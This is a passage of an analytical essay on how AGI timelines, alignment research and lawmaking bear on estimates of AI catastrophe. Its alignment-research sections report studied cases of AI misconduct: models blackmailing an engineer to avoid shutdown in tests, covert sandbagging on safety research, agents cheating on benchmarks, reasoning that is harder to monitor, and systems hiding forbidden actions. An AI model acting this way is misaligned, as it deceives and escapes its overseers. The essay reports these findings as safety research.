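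His estimate of the eventual risk has much less room to rise. He wrote that everyone would die if AGI came, and also that everyone would die if it came within five years. Taken literally, these statements imply that the date makes no difference. But he also recommended work that would yield results in 20 or 50 years, which makes sense only if people might survive an AGI that came later. His main hope was to enhance human intelligence so that smarter people could solve alignment. He thought that if people with present abilities couldn't solve it in time, producing those smarter people a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

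Suppose he would put the risk at 70% for AGI in 2075 and at nearly 100% for AGI in 2028. The 70% is only a guess, but it would make his estimate 17.5 times Pope's. If he adopted Pope's early date, the ratio would rise to nearly 25. The difference in their dates would therefore be narrowing the gap between their estimates, so it couldn't explain the gap.

Pope's risk estimate would also change little if he expected AGI at a different time. In the 2022 thread, he put the risk at 6% if AGI arrives in 2025–2030 and 4% if it arrives after 2060.

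### Do the optimists mean something weaker by AGI?

Another reply is that optimists expect AGI soon because they mean something less powerful by it. This fits Pope fairly well. He thought AI in 2028 might be like the best programmer in every computer language at once, but much faster and very cheap to run. When Shapira asked whether it could copy a strawberry cell for cell, Pope said it probably couldn't. He also complained that people used "superintelligence" without defining it. Benson-Tilsen wouldn't necessarily call Pope's 2028 system AGI.

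Pope and Benson-Tilsen both thought that current methods produce systems whose abilities stay close to their training data. Pope called a sufficiently capable system of this kind superintelligence, so he expected superintelligence soon and thought developers could control it. Benson-Tilsen thought the same limitation showed that AGI did not yet exist, and he feared the system that would eventually overcome that limitation. Some of the contrast between "early and safe" and "late and deadly" therefore comes from using similar words for different technologies.

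The definition doesn't explain all of Pope's optimism. He accepted that an algorithm capable of outmaneuvering humanity from inside a data center probably exists in principle, but he thought developers were very unlikely to find it by accident. He agreed that a system that searched enormous numbers of plans for the one that scored best would be frightening, but he thought AI was moving away from that design toward imitating successful behavior. Even if AI generalized as well as Shapira expected, Pope thought training data would determine what it used that ability for, so training could keep a more capable AI safe.

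The definition of AGI therefore affects how much of the gap between Pope and Benson-Tilsen comes from disagreement about its arrival, as in the earlier example of forecasters A and B. If AGI meant the more powerful system, arrival could explain much of the gap, because Pope doubted that anyone would build it. If AGI meant the weaker systems that Pope expected, both might consider its arrival nearly certain, and arrival would explain almost none of the gap.

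But people who define advanced AI weakly can still worry about it. Kokotajlo's milestone, an automated coder, is also limited, but he expects AI to progress quickly from there to something overwhelming. Others use a demanding definition and still expect AI soon. Hassabis defines AGI as matching people across a broad range of cognitive abilities, and he expects it within three years.

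## Formal models of alignment work racing against AI progress

Whether AGI dates or the difficulty of alignment matters more to a risk estimate depends on how far apart people are on each. A simple model puts both on the same scale. Suppose researchers solve alignment after a random time that averages a years, and developers build AGI after a random time that averages t years. The two times are independent, and both follow exponential distributions, meaning that an event that hasn't happened yet is equally likely to happen in any coming year. AGI's yearly rate is 1/t and alignment's is 1/a, so the chance that AGI comes first is AGI's share of the combined rate:

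P(AGI comes first) = (1/t) / (1/t + 1/a) = a / (a + t)

### Which disagreement matters more

| Average time to AGI | Alignment takes 2 years | Alignment takes 20 years | Alignment takes 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 29% | 80% | 98% |
| 20 years | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 40 years | 5% | 33% | 83% |

The odds that AGI comes first are a to t, so halving t has the same effect as doubling a. The difficulty of alignment matters more in this table only because the alignment values (a) differ by a factor of 100 and the AGI values (t) by a factor of 8. The probabilities in the most extreme corners are 98% and 5%. Their odds differ 800-fold, and timelines account for 31% of that gap on a log scale.

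In the February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, the middle half of respondents expected AGI in 5 to 10 years, a twofold range. The middle half of their risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%, a sixfold range in odds. If AGI without alignment always led to catastrophe, differences in expected dates could explain at most 38% of the spread in risk estimates, measured in log odds. Even that would require everyone with an earlier date to also give a higher risk.

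The difference is larger between Quintin Pope and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Alignment would have to take about ten weeks for the model to reproduce Pope's 4% risk with AGI five years away on average. It would have to take about 1,400 years to give Benson-Tilsen's 95% risk with an average wait of 75 years, the figure implied by Benson-Tilsen's median date for AGI. The average waits for AGI differ by a factor of 15, while the implied alignment times differ by a factor of nearly 7,000.

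Pope's low estimate could also come from a belief that unaligned AGI would usually do little harm. Multiplying the formula by c, the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives before alignment is solved, accounts for this. If c is 10% and alignment takes 20 years, moving AGI from 20 years away to 5 years away raises the risk from 5% to 8%, instead of from 50% to 80%. People who doubt that misalignment would be disastrous therefore also have less reason to worry about AGI arriving early.

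A variant of the model can be compared with forecasts for particular arrival dates. If AGI arrives exactly T years from now, the chance that alignment remains unsolved is e^(−T/a), where a is the average time needed to solve alignment. If a is 20 years, that chance is 78% after 5 years, 37% after 20 and 14% after 40. In the 2022 forecasting thread, the typical respondent's risk estimate halved when AGI arrived about 40 years later, which implies that a is 58 years. No single value of a fits the Metaculus forecasts. They fall from 50% to 28% between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, which implies about 13 years, but they barely change after 2050, which implies more than 400.

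### When better models drive alignment

In the model so far, progress on alignment depends only on how many years pass. Suppose instead that researchers learn how to align advanced systems only by working with increasingly advanced ones. Slower AI progress would then slow alignment by the same proportion. If the wait for AGI doubled from 20 years to 40, the wait for alignment would double too, and the chance that AGI came first would stay at 50%.

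A mixture of the two needs one more number, g, for the help that better models provide on the way to AGI. If better models were the only source of progress, the odds that alignment came first would be g to 1. Alignment's yearly rate becomes 1/a + g/t, and the formula becomes:

P(AGI comes first) = 1 / (1 + g + t/a)

The three cases below all give 50% when AGI is 20 years away.

| Average time to AGI | Years only (a = 20, g = 0) | Half and half (a = 40, g = 0.5) | Better models only (g = 1) |
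|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 80% | 62% | 50% |
| 20 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40 years | 33% | 40% | 50% |

AGI arriving in 5 years instead of 20 raises the risk by 30 percentage points in the first case, 12 in the second and zero in the third. The size of the increase depends on how t/a, the contribution from years of work, compares with 1 + g. If better models help a great deal, so that g is 9, the risk is close to 10% at either date, even if a year of research contributes as much as in the first case. If alignment takes 200 years and better models don't help, the earlier date raises the risk only from 91% to 98%. Early arrival therefore raises risk estimates most for people who think that alignment is hard but feasible within decades, and that years of work help more than access to better models.

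Judging which case is closest to the truth requires looking at the record of alignment research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) allows for a mixture of the cases by letting the protection gained from each month of safety research vary with how capable current models are. However, the paper's numerical scenario keeps that gain constant, so extra months help as much early on as later.

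### Step risk, state risk and the break-even point

Waiting for alignment adds state risk, which builds up each year that other dangers, such as nuclear weapons, continue. But the delay can reduce the step risk of creating superintelligence if people use the time to prepare.

McAleese compared the two by guessing that the risk was 50% in 2022 and fell by one percentage point a year. He chose 50% as a value between his own estimate that the risk might be 90% or more if nobody had worked on alignment and the 10% this century that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* gave, assuming people would make a serious effort. He assumed a straight-line decline because he saw reasons for progress both to slow down and to speed up. Research might slow down once people had solved the easier problems, but the field was growing, and its experiments would become more relevant as AI came to resemble the eventual superintelligence.

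For the other dangers, McAleese used Ord's estimates. Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics together add about 0.003% of risk a year, roughly 1/300 of the risk that a year of alignment research would remove. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies, which McAleese also treated as step risks, add a total of about 8% this century.

McAleese's break-even rule is to delay superintelligence as long as another year reduces AI risk by more than it adds in other risks. With his numbers, delay is worthwhile while other risks stay below about 1% a year. A more exact version divides the yearly fall in AI risk by the chance that AI would go well, because another catastrophe destroys humanity's future only if AI wouldn't have destroyed it anyway. The break-even point is then 2% a year when AI risk is 50%, and it falls toward 1% as AI becomes safer.

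The table below applies the rule across McAleese's tenfold margin of error in either direction. It spreads the 8% from other technologies evenly over the century and assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end all other risks.

| Delay | AI risk falls 0.1 points a year | 1 point a year | 10 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years | 49.4% | 40.5% | 0.9% |
| 50 years | 47.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
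| 100 years | 45.2% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Some delay reduces the total risk in every column, but how much depends almost entirely on the assumed slope. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still conclude from the first column that a decade hardly matters. The result also depends on when the other dangers come. If all 8% of that risk fell within the next decade, it would add about 0.8% a year, which is below the middle column's break-even point of 2% but well above the first column's 0.2%. McAleese drew no firm conclusion about these technologies, because their risk might equal or exceed that from AI. He also thought that delay could make AI itself more dangerous, for example by making powerful hardware cheap.

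AI can bring both state risk and step risk. In Gan's model, state risk builds up because a system already in use has new chances to escape control every month. Step risk comes from training stronger systems, and each gain in capability adds a separate danger. Slowing development therefore adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged unless safety research improves in the meantime.

### Bostrom's model of the best delay

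Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs deaths from ordinary causes against the risk from AI, counting only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them about 1,400 years by cutting their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. In his model, a failed launch would kill everyone at once. If the only choices were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase average life expectancy unless the risk of failure exceeded 97%.

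When waiting is possible, Bostrom assumes that safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The delay that maximizes expected years of life is then:

Best delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400). A negative result means that immediate launch is best. These are some of the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports:

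| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 50%, the best delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. When safety improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little benefit, and when it improves very fast, the safety work is finished too soon to need a long delay.

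The formula also implies that two people who agree about the pace of safety work but disagree about today's risk would choose different launch dates but accept the same risk at launch. If safety work progresses 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, whether it started at 50% or 80%.

That final risk depends heavily on whose lives count. If the aim were instead to maximize humanity's chance of long-run survival, with other existential risks at the previous table's 0.09% a year, AI risk would have to fall below 1% before launch. If it started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, that would take 39 years instead of 9.4. Both calculations assume the same AI risk at each launch date, so people who agree about how risky early AGI is can still want it launched decades apart.

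Bostrom adds a version in which safety work speeds up once developers have built an AGI-capable system but not yet deployed it, because researchers could then test the real system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, risk falls by 5% a year for the five years before that point, then at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years and 25% for one more year, after which it falls more slowly. The 0.3 years at the 70% rate reduce risk by about as much as seven years at the earlier 5% rate would.

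If the risk starts at 50%, taking the five years and then pausing for 1.3 more lowers it to 20%. If developers had the system immediately and paused for the same 1.3 years, the risk would be 26%. The second option comes out better in Bostrom's calculation because fewer people would die waiting, and because this version gives extra weight to earlier years and to the better life that AGI might bring. Early arrival is still six percentage points riskier in this scenario, but the timing of the pause matters more than the five years before it.

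Another version adds safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers would then wait longer after failures and launch sooner after passes, instead of setting a launch date in advance. In the scenario above, if they began with no idea how dangerous the system was, testing would lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%.

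### Replies to Bostrom

Most of the published criticism concerns Bostrom's values rather than his assumptions about safety research. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations and most of what living people want beyond their own well-being. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He also argues that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom doesn't discuss.

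A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and wouldn't endorse that view on its own. He also warns in the paper that nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives and that a badly designed pause could backfire, so he doesn't base a policy on the model alone.

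### Competition between developers

In these models, one decision-maker controls when advanced AI arrives. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can cut safety precautions to improve its chance of winning, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when winning depends more on taking risks than on skill. The danger also increases when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team in a close race has more reason to cut precautions.

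That model doesn't include dates, but we can add competition to the two-clock model, using invented numbers. Suppose AGI and alignment are both 20 years away, so the chance that AGI comes first is 50%. If a race halves the wait for AGI, that chance rises to 67%. If the race also takes half the effort away from alignment, the wait for alignment doubles to 40 years and the chance rises to 80%. On a log-odds scale, half of the total increase comes from the earlier arrival of AGI and half from the reduced effort on alignment.

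The reason someone expects AGI early therefore matters. Someone who expects it because companies are racing also has reason to expect weak precautions, while someone who thinks AGI is easy to build doesn't. Belief in a race could lead people to give both early dates and high risk estimates, even if nobody thought that more time helped alignment.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rival states that choose when to deploy. More research time improves safety, with diminishing returns, so a state that deploys early to win the race accepts a higher chance of disaster for both. Early deployment is more dangerous by assumption, because the model requires the rate of safety learning to be above zero. Gan instead represents the rival only as a deadline, and allows at most 12 months of delay because the AI Futures Project estimated that a rival would need about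 a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

### Growth and spending on safety

Faster progress could also make people safer by making them richer. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later developed with Philip Trammell, models an economy in which some scientists work on raising consumption and others on safety technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so they become more willing to pay for survival and move scientists into safety. In Bostrom's summary, the danger is greatest when a society can build catastrophic technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the risk in the short run, but it may also shorten this period and improve the chance of surviving it.

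Suppose the dangerous period lasts 100 years and carries a 0.1% risk each year, for a total of 9.5%. If growth doubled and the period ended in 50 years, the total would fall to 4.9%. But if the danger came from each new technology rather than from each year, the same technologies would arrive in half the time, the yearly risk would double, and the total would still be 9.5%. Gan, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) separate these two kinds of risk. Faster growth reduces the first kind, provided that greater wealth leads to more spending on safety.

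This is a model of technology in general, and it applies to AGI only if safety spending can keep up with a very rapid transition. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about timing, that developers should put more of their computing power into safety early on, because what they learn protects every later system. Much of the difference comes from the period each model covers. Gan's lasts 18 months at full speed and the danger ends with it, so there is little time to wait for greater wealth.

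### Measured inputs and guesses

These models' best-measured inputs are not about AI safety. Death rates and life expectancy come from population statistics, and Gan cites measurements showing that the computing power used to train AI has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Estimates of extinction risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes have some basis in the geological record, but those for nuclear war and engineered pandemics rely mostly on judgment.

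How much early arrival matters depends on inputs that are guesses. Nobody has measured how long alignment will take, how likely an unaligned AGI is to cause a catastrophe, or, as Gan points out, how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. McAleese and Bostrom both assume that risk falls with time, so their results can't be evidence that it does.

A model that assumes a slope can still show what the assumption implies and how much the result changes if the assumption is wrong. In Gan's work on computing power, shifting it from customers to early safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The policy helps in both cases, but the remaining risk depends mostly on the starting figure. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

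A model can also be used to calculate how quickly safety research would have to reduce danger for a plan to work. In Gan's main scenario, a regulator wants to cap the risk of catastrophe at around 1% a month and delay development by no more than a year. Without new safety research, the most advanced system would be about 57 times too dangerous, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that would take at least 17.2 months, even with all the developer's computing power. The regulator has 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 of delay. If safety research were only half as productive as assumed, the same work would take more than 34 months, and no division of computing power could meet both limits.

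## Alignment research: whether progress needs years or better models

How much AGI arriving early would hurt alignment research depends on whether the research needs years of work or access to better models. If it needs AI systems close to the ones that could cause a catastrophe, most of the useful work can start only shortly before the dangerous systems exist, and the years before that contribute little.

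### The case for better models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early argument for studying the most capable models available. It gives four reasons:

- The most serious problems might appear only in AI near the human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides of a question to help a person judge the answer.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
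- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic also warned that, until very powerful AI exists, a world where alignment is close to impossible might look just like one where it is easy. Decades of good results with weaker models would then be poor evidence of safety. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones.

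Although Anthropic argued that alignment research needs better models, it also said it might prefer AI progress slow enough for the transition to take centuries. It has a commercial interest in the argument because it builds and sells frontier models. It acknowledged that research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

### The case for years

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defended long-term research and recommended projects that would pay off in 20 or 50 years. If aligning AGI requires a basic understanding of how minds work, better language models won't necessarily provide it. He also hoped for the enhancement of human intelligence, which could take even longer, since people enhanced before birth would need two decades or more to grow up and learn the field.

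Training ordinary researchers also takes years, which is one reason Daniel Kokotajlo was more hopeful about a slow future. Some tests are slow too, because the failures they are meant to detect appear only after a system has worked on its own for a long time.

Both sides could be right about different problems. Results from 2026 suggest that strong models already speed up work on failures that people know how to measure, but help much less with work that requires judgment.

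### Strong researchers and small test models

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research largely by themselves. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten failures in far weaker open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

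Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. The agents could build on each other's results, but the rules barred them from copying the behavior of a stronger model.

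For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held up in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favors the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. But they also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

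Better models can help alignment researchers by revealing new problems or by doing the research themselves. This experiment is evidence that they can do the research. It doesn't support the claim that the problems appear only in large models, because a model with 2 billion parameters was enough to study deception and one with 3 billion was enough to study power seeking. But a small model that states a falsehood under pressure may have little in common with a capable system that plans to deceive its developers.

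The agents also benefited from years of human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers, which built on work from 2023. For jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, they used a technique from 2024. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from the sycophancy experiment, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement instead of 29%, though each figure comes from a single run. People had also built and checked the benchmarks. Improvements from optimizing for one benchmark didn't generalize, so the agents needed several good tests for each failure. If equally capable agents had existed in 2020, they would have had far fewer methods and tests to build on.

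In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached an alignment score of 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. If this approach works more generally, each generation of models could help align the next. However, the score covers only the same ten failures, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment.

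### Research that is hard to judge

Agents can improve a model through trial and error only if they can check whether each attempt worked. Much alignment research has no such check, especially work on dangers that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured whether AI could at least recognize good research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner, and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

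The best model on this test, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favorite in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic work. None of the other models tested clearly beat guessing either.

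So far, models have become much more capable in general without becoming clearly better at judging safety research. This weakens the argument that better models will solve alignment regardless of how much time people have.

The gap between AI and human judgment may still be easier to close than it looks. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, which implies it was right about only around a quarter of the other 18, in which both proposals addressed the same question. On those 18 pairs, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Letting Fable 5 reason for longer also raised its overall score from 48% to 60%.

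The 77% figure overstates how reliable human judgment is. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among confident judgments made after discussion, and Baig and colleagues reached 77% by keeping only pairs with a large difference in scores. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts rather than how the research would turn out. If researchers develop good judgment by seeing which projects succeed over many years, an early AGI date would leave fewer people with that experience.

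Poor judgment would become more dangerous if AI did most of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, considers a plan in which each AI system helps align a more capable successor. A system's alignment research could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe they had aligned the successor, even if the first system had tried its best.

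A better model might not try its best at alignment research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses evidence that a leading model secretly does worse work on safety research. Chen and colleagues found that their agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was crude, such as resubmitting the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but they note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Stronger models could therefore produce far more research without producing more that people can trust, and checking it could become the slowest part of the work.

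### What carries over from older models

Years of work on weaker models are more useful if the lessons still apply to stronger ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In tests using fictional scenarios, the models sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer, to reach a goal or avoid being shut down.

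The main cause seems to have been that nearly all the safety training consisted of chat conversations. This had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat, but it did not prepare the models to act on their own with software tools. Studying chatbots alone would probably not have revealed the problem, which supports Anthropic's 2023 argument. But the change in what the models were doing mattered as well as their greater capability.

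The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of additional training, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of good behavior in situations like the tests | 15% |
| A similar amount, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | 3% |
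| 85 million tokens of the version with reasons | 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice conversations looked much less like the tests, since a person faced the dilemma and the model only offered advice. But training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests, and it gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of the model's behavior. Training on situations like the tests could lower the test scores without making the model behave better elsewhere.

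Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, and has seen improvements. Opus 4.5 came out about six months after Claude 4 and scored zero on the original tests of misbehavior, so finding and largely fixing this problem took months rather than years. Kutasov and colleagues had no systematic evidence about how the methods would work on more capable models.

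Later work gives more reason for caution. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. A method that works on one model could therefore fail on the next because their earlier training differed, even if they were equally capable.

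Some problems also become serious only as models improve. Developers often look for bad behavior by reading what a model writes as it works. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers could have predicted years ago that this kind of monitoring would become less reliable, but they couldn't have measured the change in models that still needed to write out their steps. This supports Anthropic's 2023 argument more strongly than the small-model experiments do, since those concerned problems that weak models already had.

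Lindsey's team at Anthropic tries to understand what happens inside AI models. Over the past year it has moved from a long-term effort to explain them fully toward work that should improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team, from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring the results.

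These decisions suggest that researchers with access to strong models find them useful to study now. The decisions are weaker evidence against long-term research, because nobody learns whether an abandoned project would have succeeded. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* cited Newton and Darwin to argue that nobody could have predicted how the most important scientific breakthroughs would be useful. If researchers drop slow projects because they expect AGI soon, most new results will come from quick experiments on current models, whether or not slow projects would have achieved more.

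### Time with strong but not yet dangerous models

Joseph Carlsmith wants people to try extremely hard to use AI labor to make alignment more manageable. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, he treats automating the research as an especially important part of that effort and examines how it could fail. If AI does most of the work, a crucial question is how long researchers will have models capable enough to do it but not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Eli Lifland noted in 2022 that even if AGI takes longer to arrive, researchers could have less time with strong systems.

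In the invented example below, people complete one unit of alignment research a year from 2027 onward. Strong models add ten units a year from when they first exist until AGI arrives.

| | AGI in 2031, strong models from 2027 | AGI in 2046, strong models from 2045 | AGI in 2046, strong models from 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of human research | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| Years with strong models | 4 | 1 | 10 |
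| Research by people | 4 | 19 | 19 |
| Research by AI | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Total | 44 | 29 | 119 |

In the middle column, AGI arrives 15 years later than in the first, but about a third less research gets done. In the last column, AGI arrives just as late, but researchers have strong models for ten years beforehand, and the total is much higher. If strong models added fewer than five units a year instead of ten, the middle column's total would be higher than the first's.

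AI could contribute a lot to solving problems that have good tests. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, while their AI agents cost about $4 an hour to run. For research that is hard to judge, the TASTE results give little reason to expect as much from AI yet, so years of human work may still matter more.

Even very fast AI researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. Five agents together tried about 150 methods for each failure, or roughly 30 rounds per agent, in no more than two days. If each round had taken five days, the same work would have taken five months. More agents could run more experiments at once, but they would still have to wait for results before they could learn from them. Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only when agents work for days at a time. They worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities,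 which are easier to measure.

The period when models are strong but not yet dangerous may already have begun, but it is hard to tell when it ends. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues judged that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. In August, Chen and colleagues showed that AI could do some useful alignment research. By December, Lindsey was describing incidents in which AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. These incidents were not catastrophes, but they suggest that a model can become dangerous in some ways while still a poor judge of safety research.

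The date AGI arrives doesn't by itself determine how long alignment researchers will have strong models to work with beforehand. If progress is steady, they could have several years with such models even if AGI comes early. A late arrival could still leave them almost no time if AGI depends on one missing idea, or if capabilities jump after a slowdown.

Forecasters who agree on when AGI will arrive may still disagree about when AI will become good at alignment research, which makes it harder to measure how much timelines explain disagreement about risk. Suppose two forecasters both expect AGI in 2035, but one expects models that are good at alignment research eight years earlier and the other expects them only one year earlier. They may give very different risks for AGI in 2035. A comparison that holds the AGI date fixed would attribute the whole gap to conditional risk, even though it could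 come from their disagreement about when those models will arrive. To find out, a survey would need to ask for that date as well as the date when AI will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

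## Lawmaking: whether extra years bring better preparation

Extra years before AGI could also give governments time to prepare, but whether they would use it depends on what makes them act. If expertise and institutions build up steadily, every year of delay helps. If lawmakers act mainly when a powerful model or an accident alarms them, years without such an alarm add little, and the time between the alarm and AGI matters more.

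Readiness is easier to check if it means having legal duties for developers, evaluators with guaranteed access to models, the power to stop a dangerous release, and agreements between states. Developers are free to ignore voluntary promises and draft bills, although both may lead to these measures.

### Laws since 2021

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or lending, were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Even without another delay, the first of these duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal.

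This delay matters less for catastrophe than for everyday harms, because a separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. Developers' duties under that part began in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them were due to start a year later. Article 93 allows the Commission to make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Three US states have also passed laws that bind the largest developers.

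| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |

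CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on this approach, in which developers write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. None of the three laws requires state approval before a release.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for frontier models that existed by early December. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

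The proposals differ in how much they would require. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt development almost at once, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay its biggest problem. The current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters of all three will have to start again in the next one.

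Agreements between states are the least developed of the four. The AI treaty that the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024 covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't limit how capable models may become. The UN planned its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, for July 2026.

### AGI in 2028, 2035 or 2050

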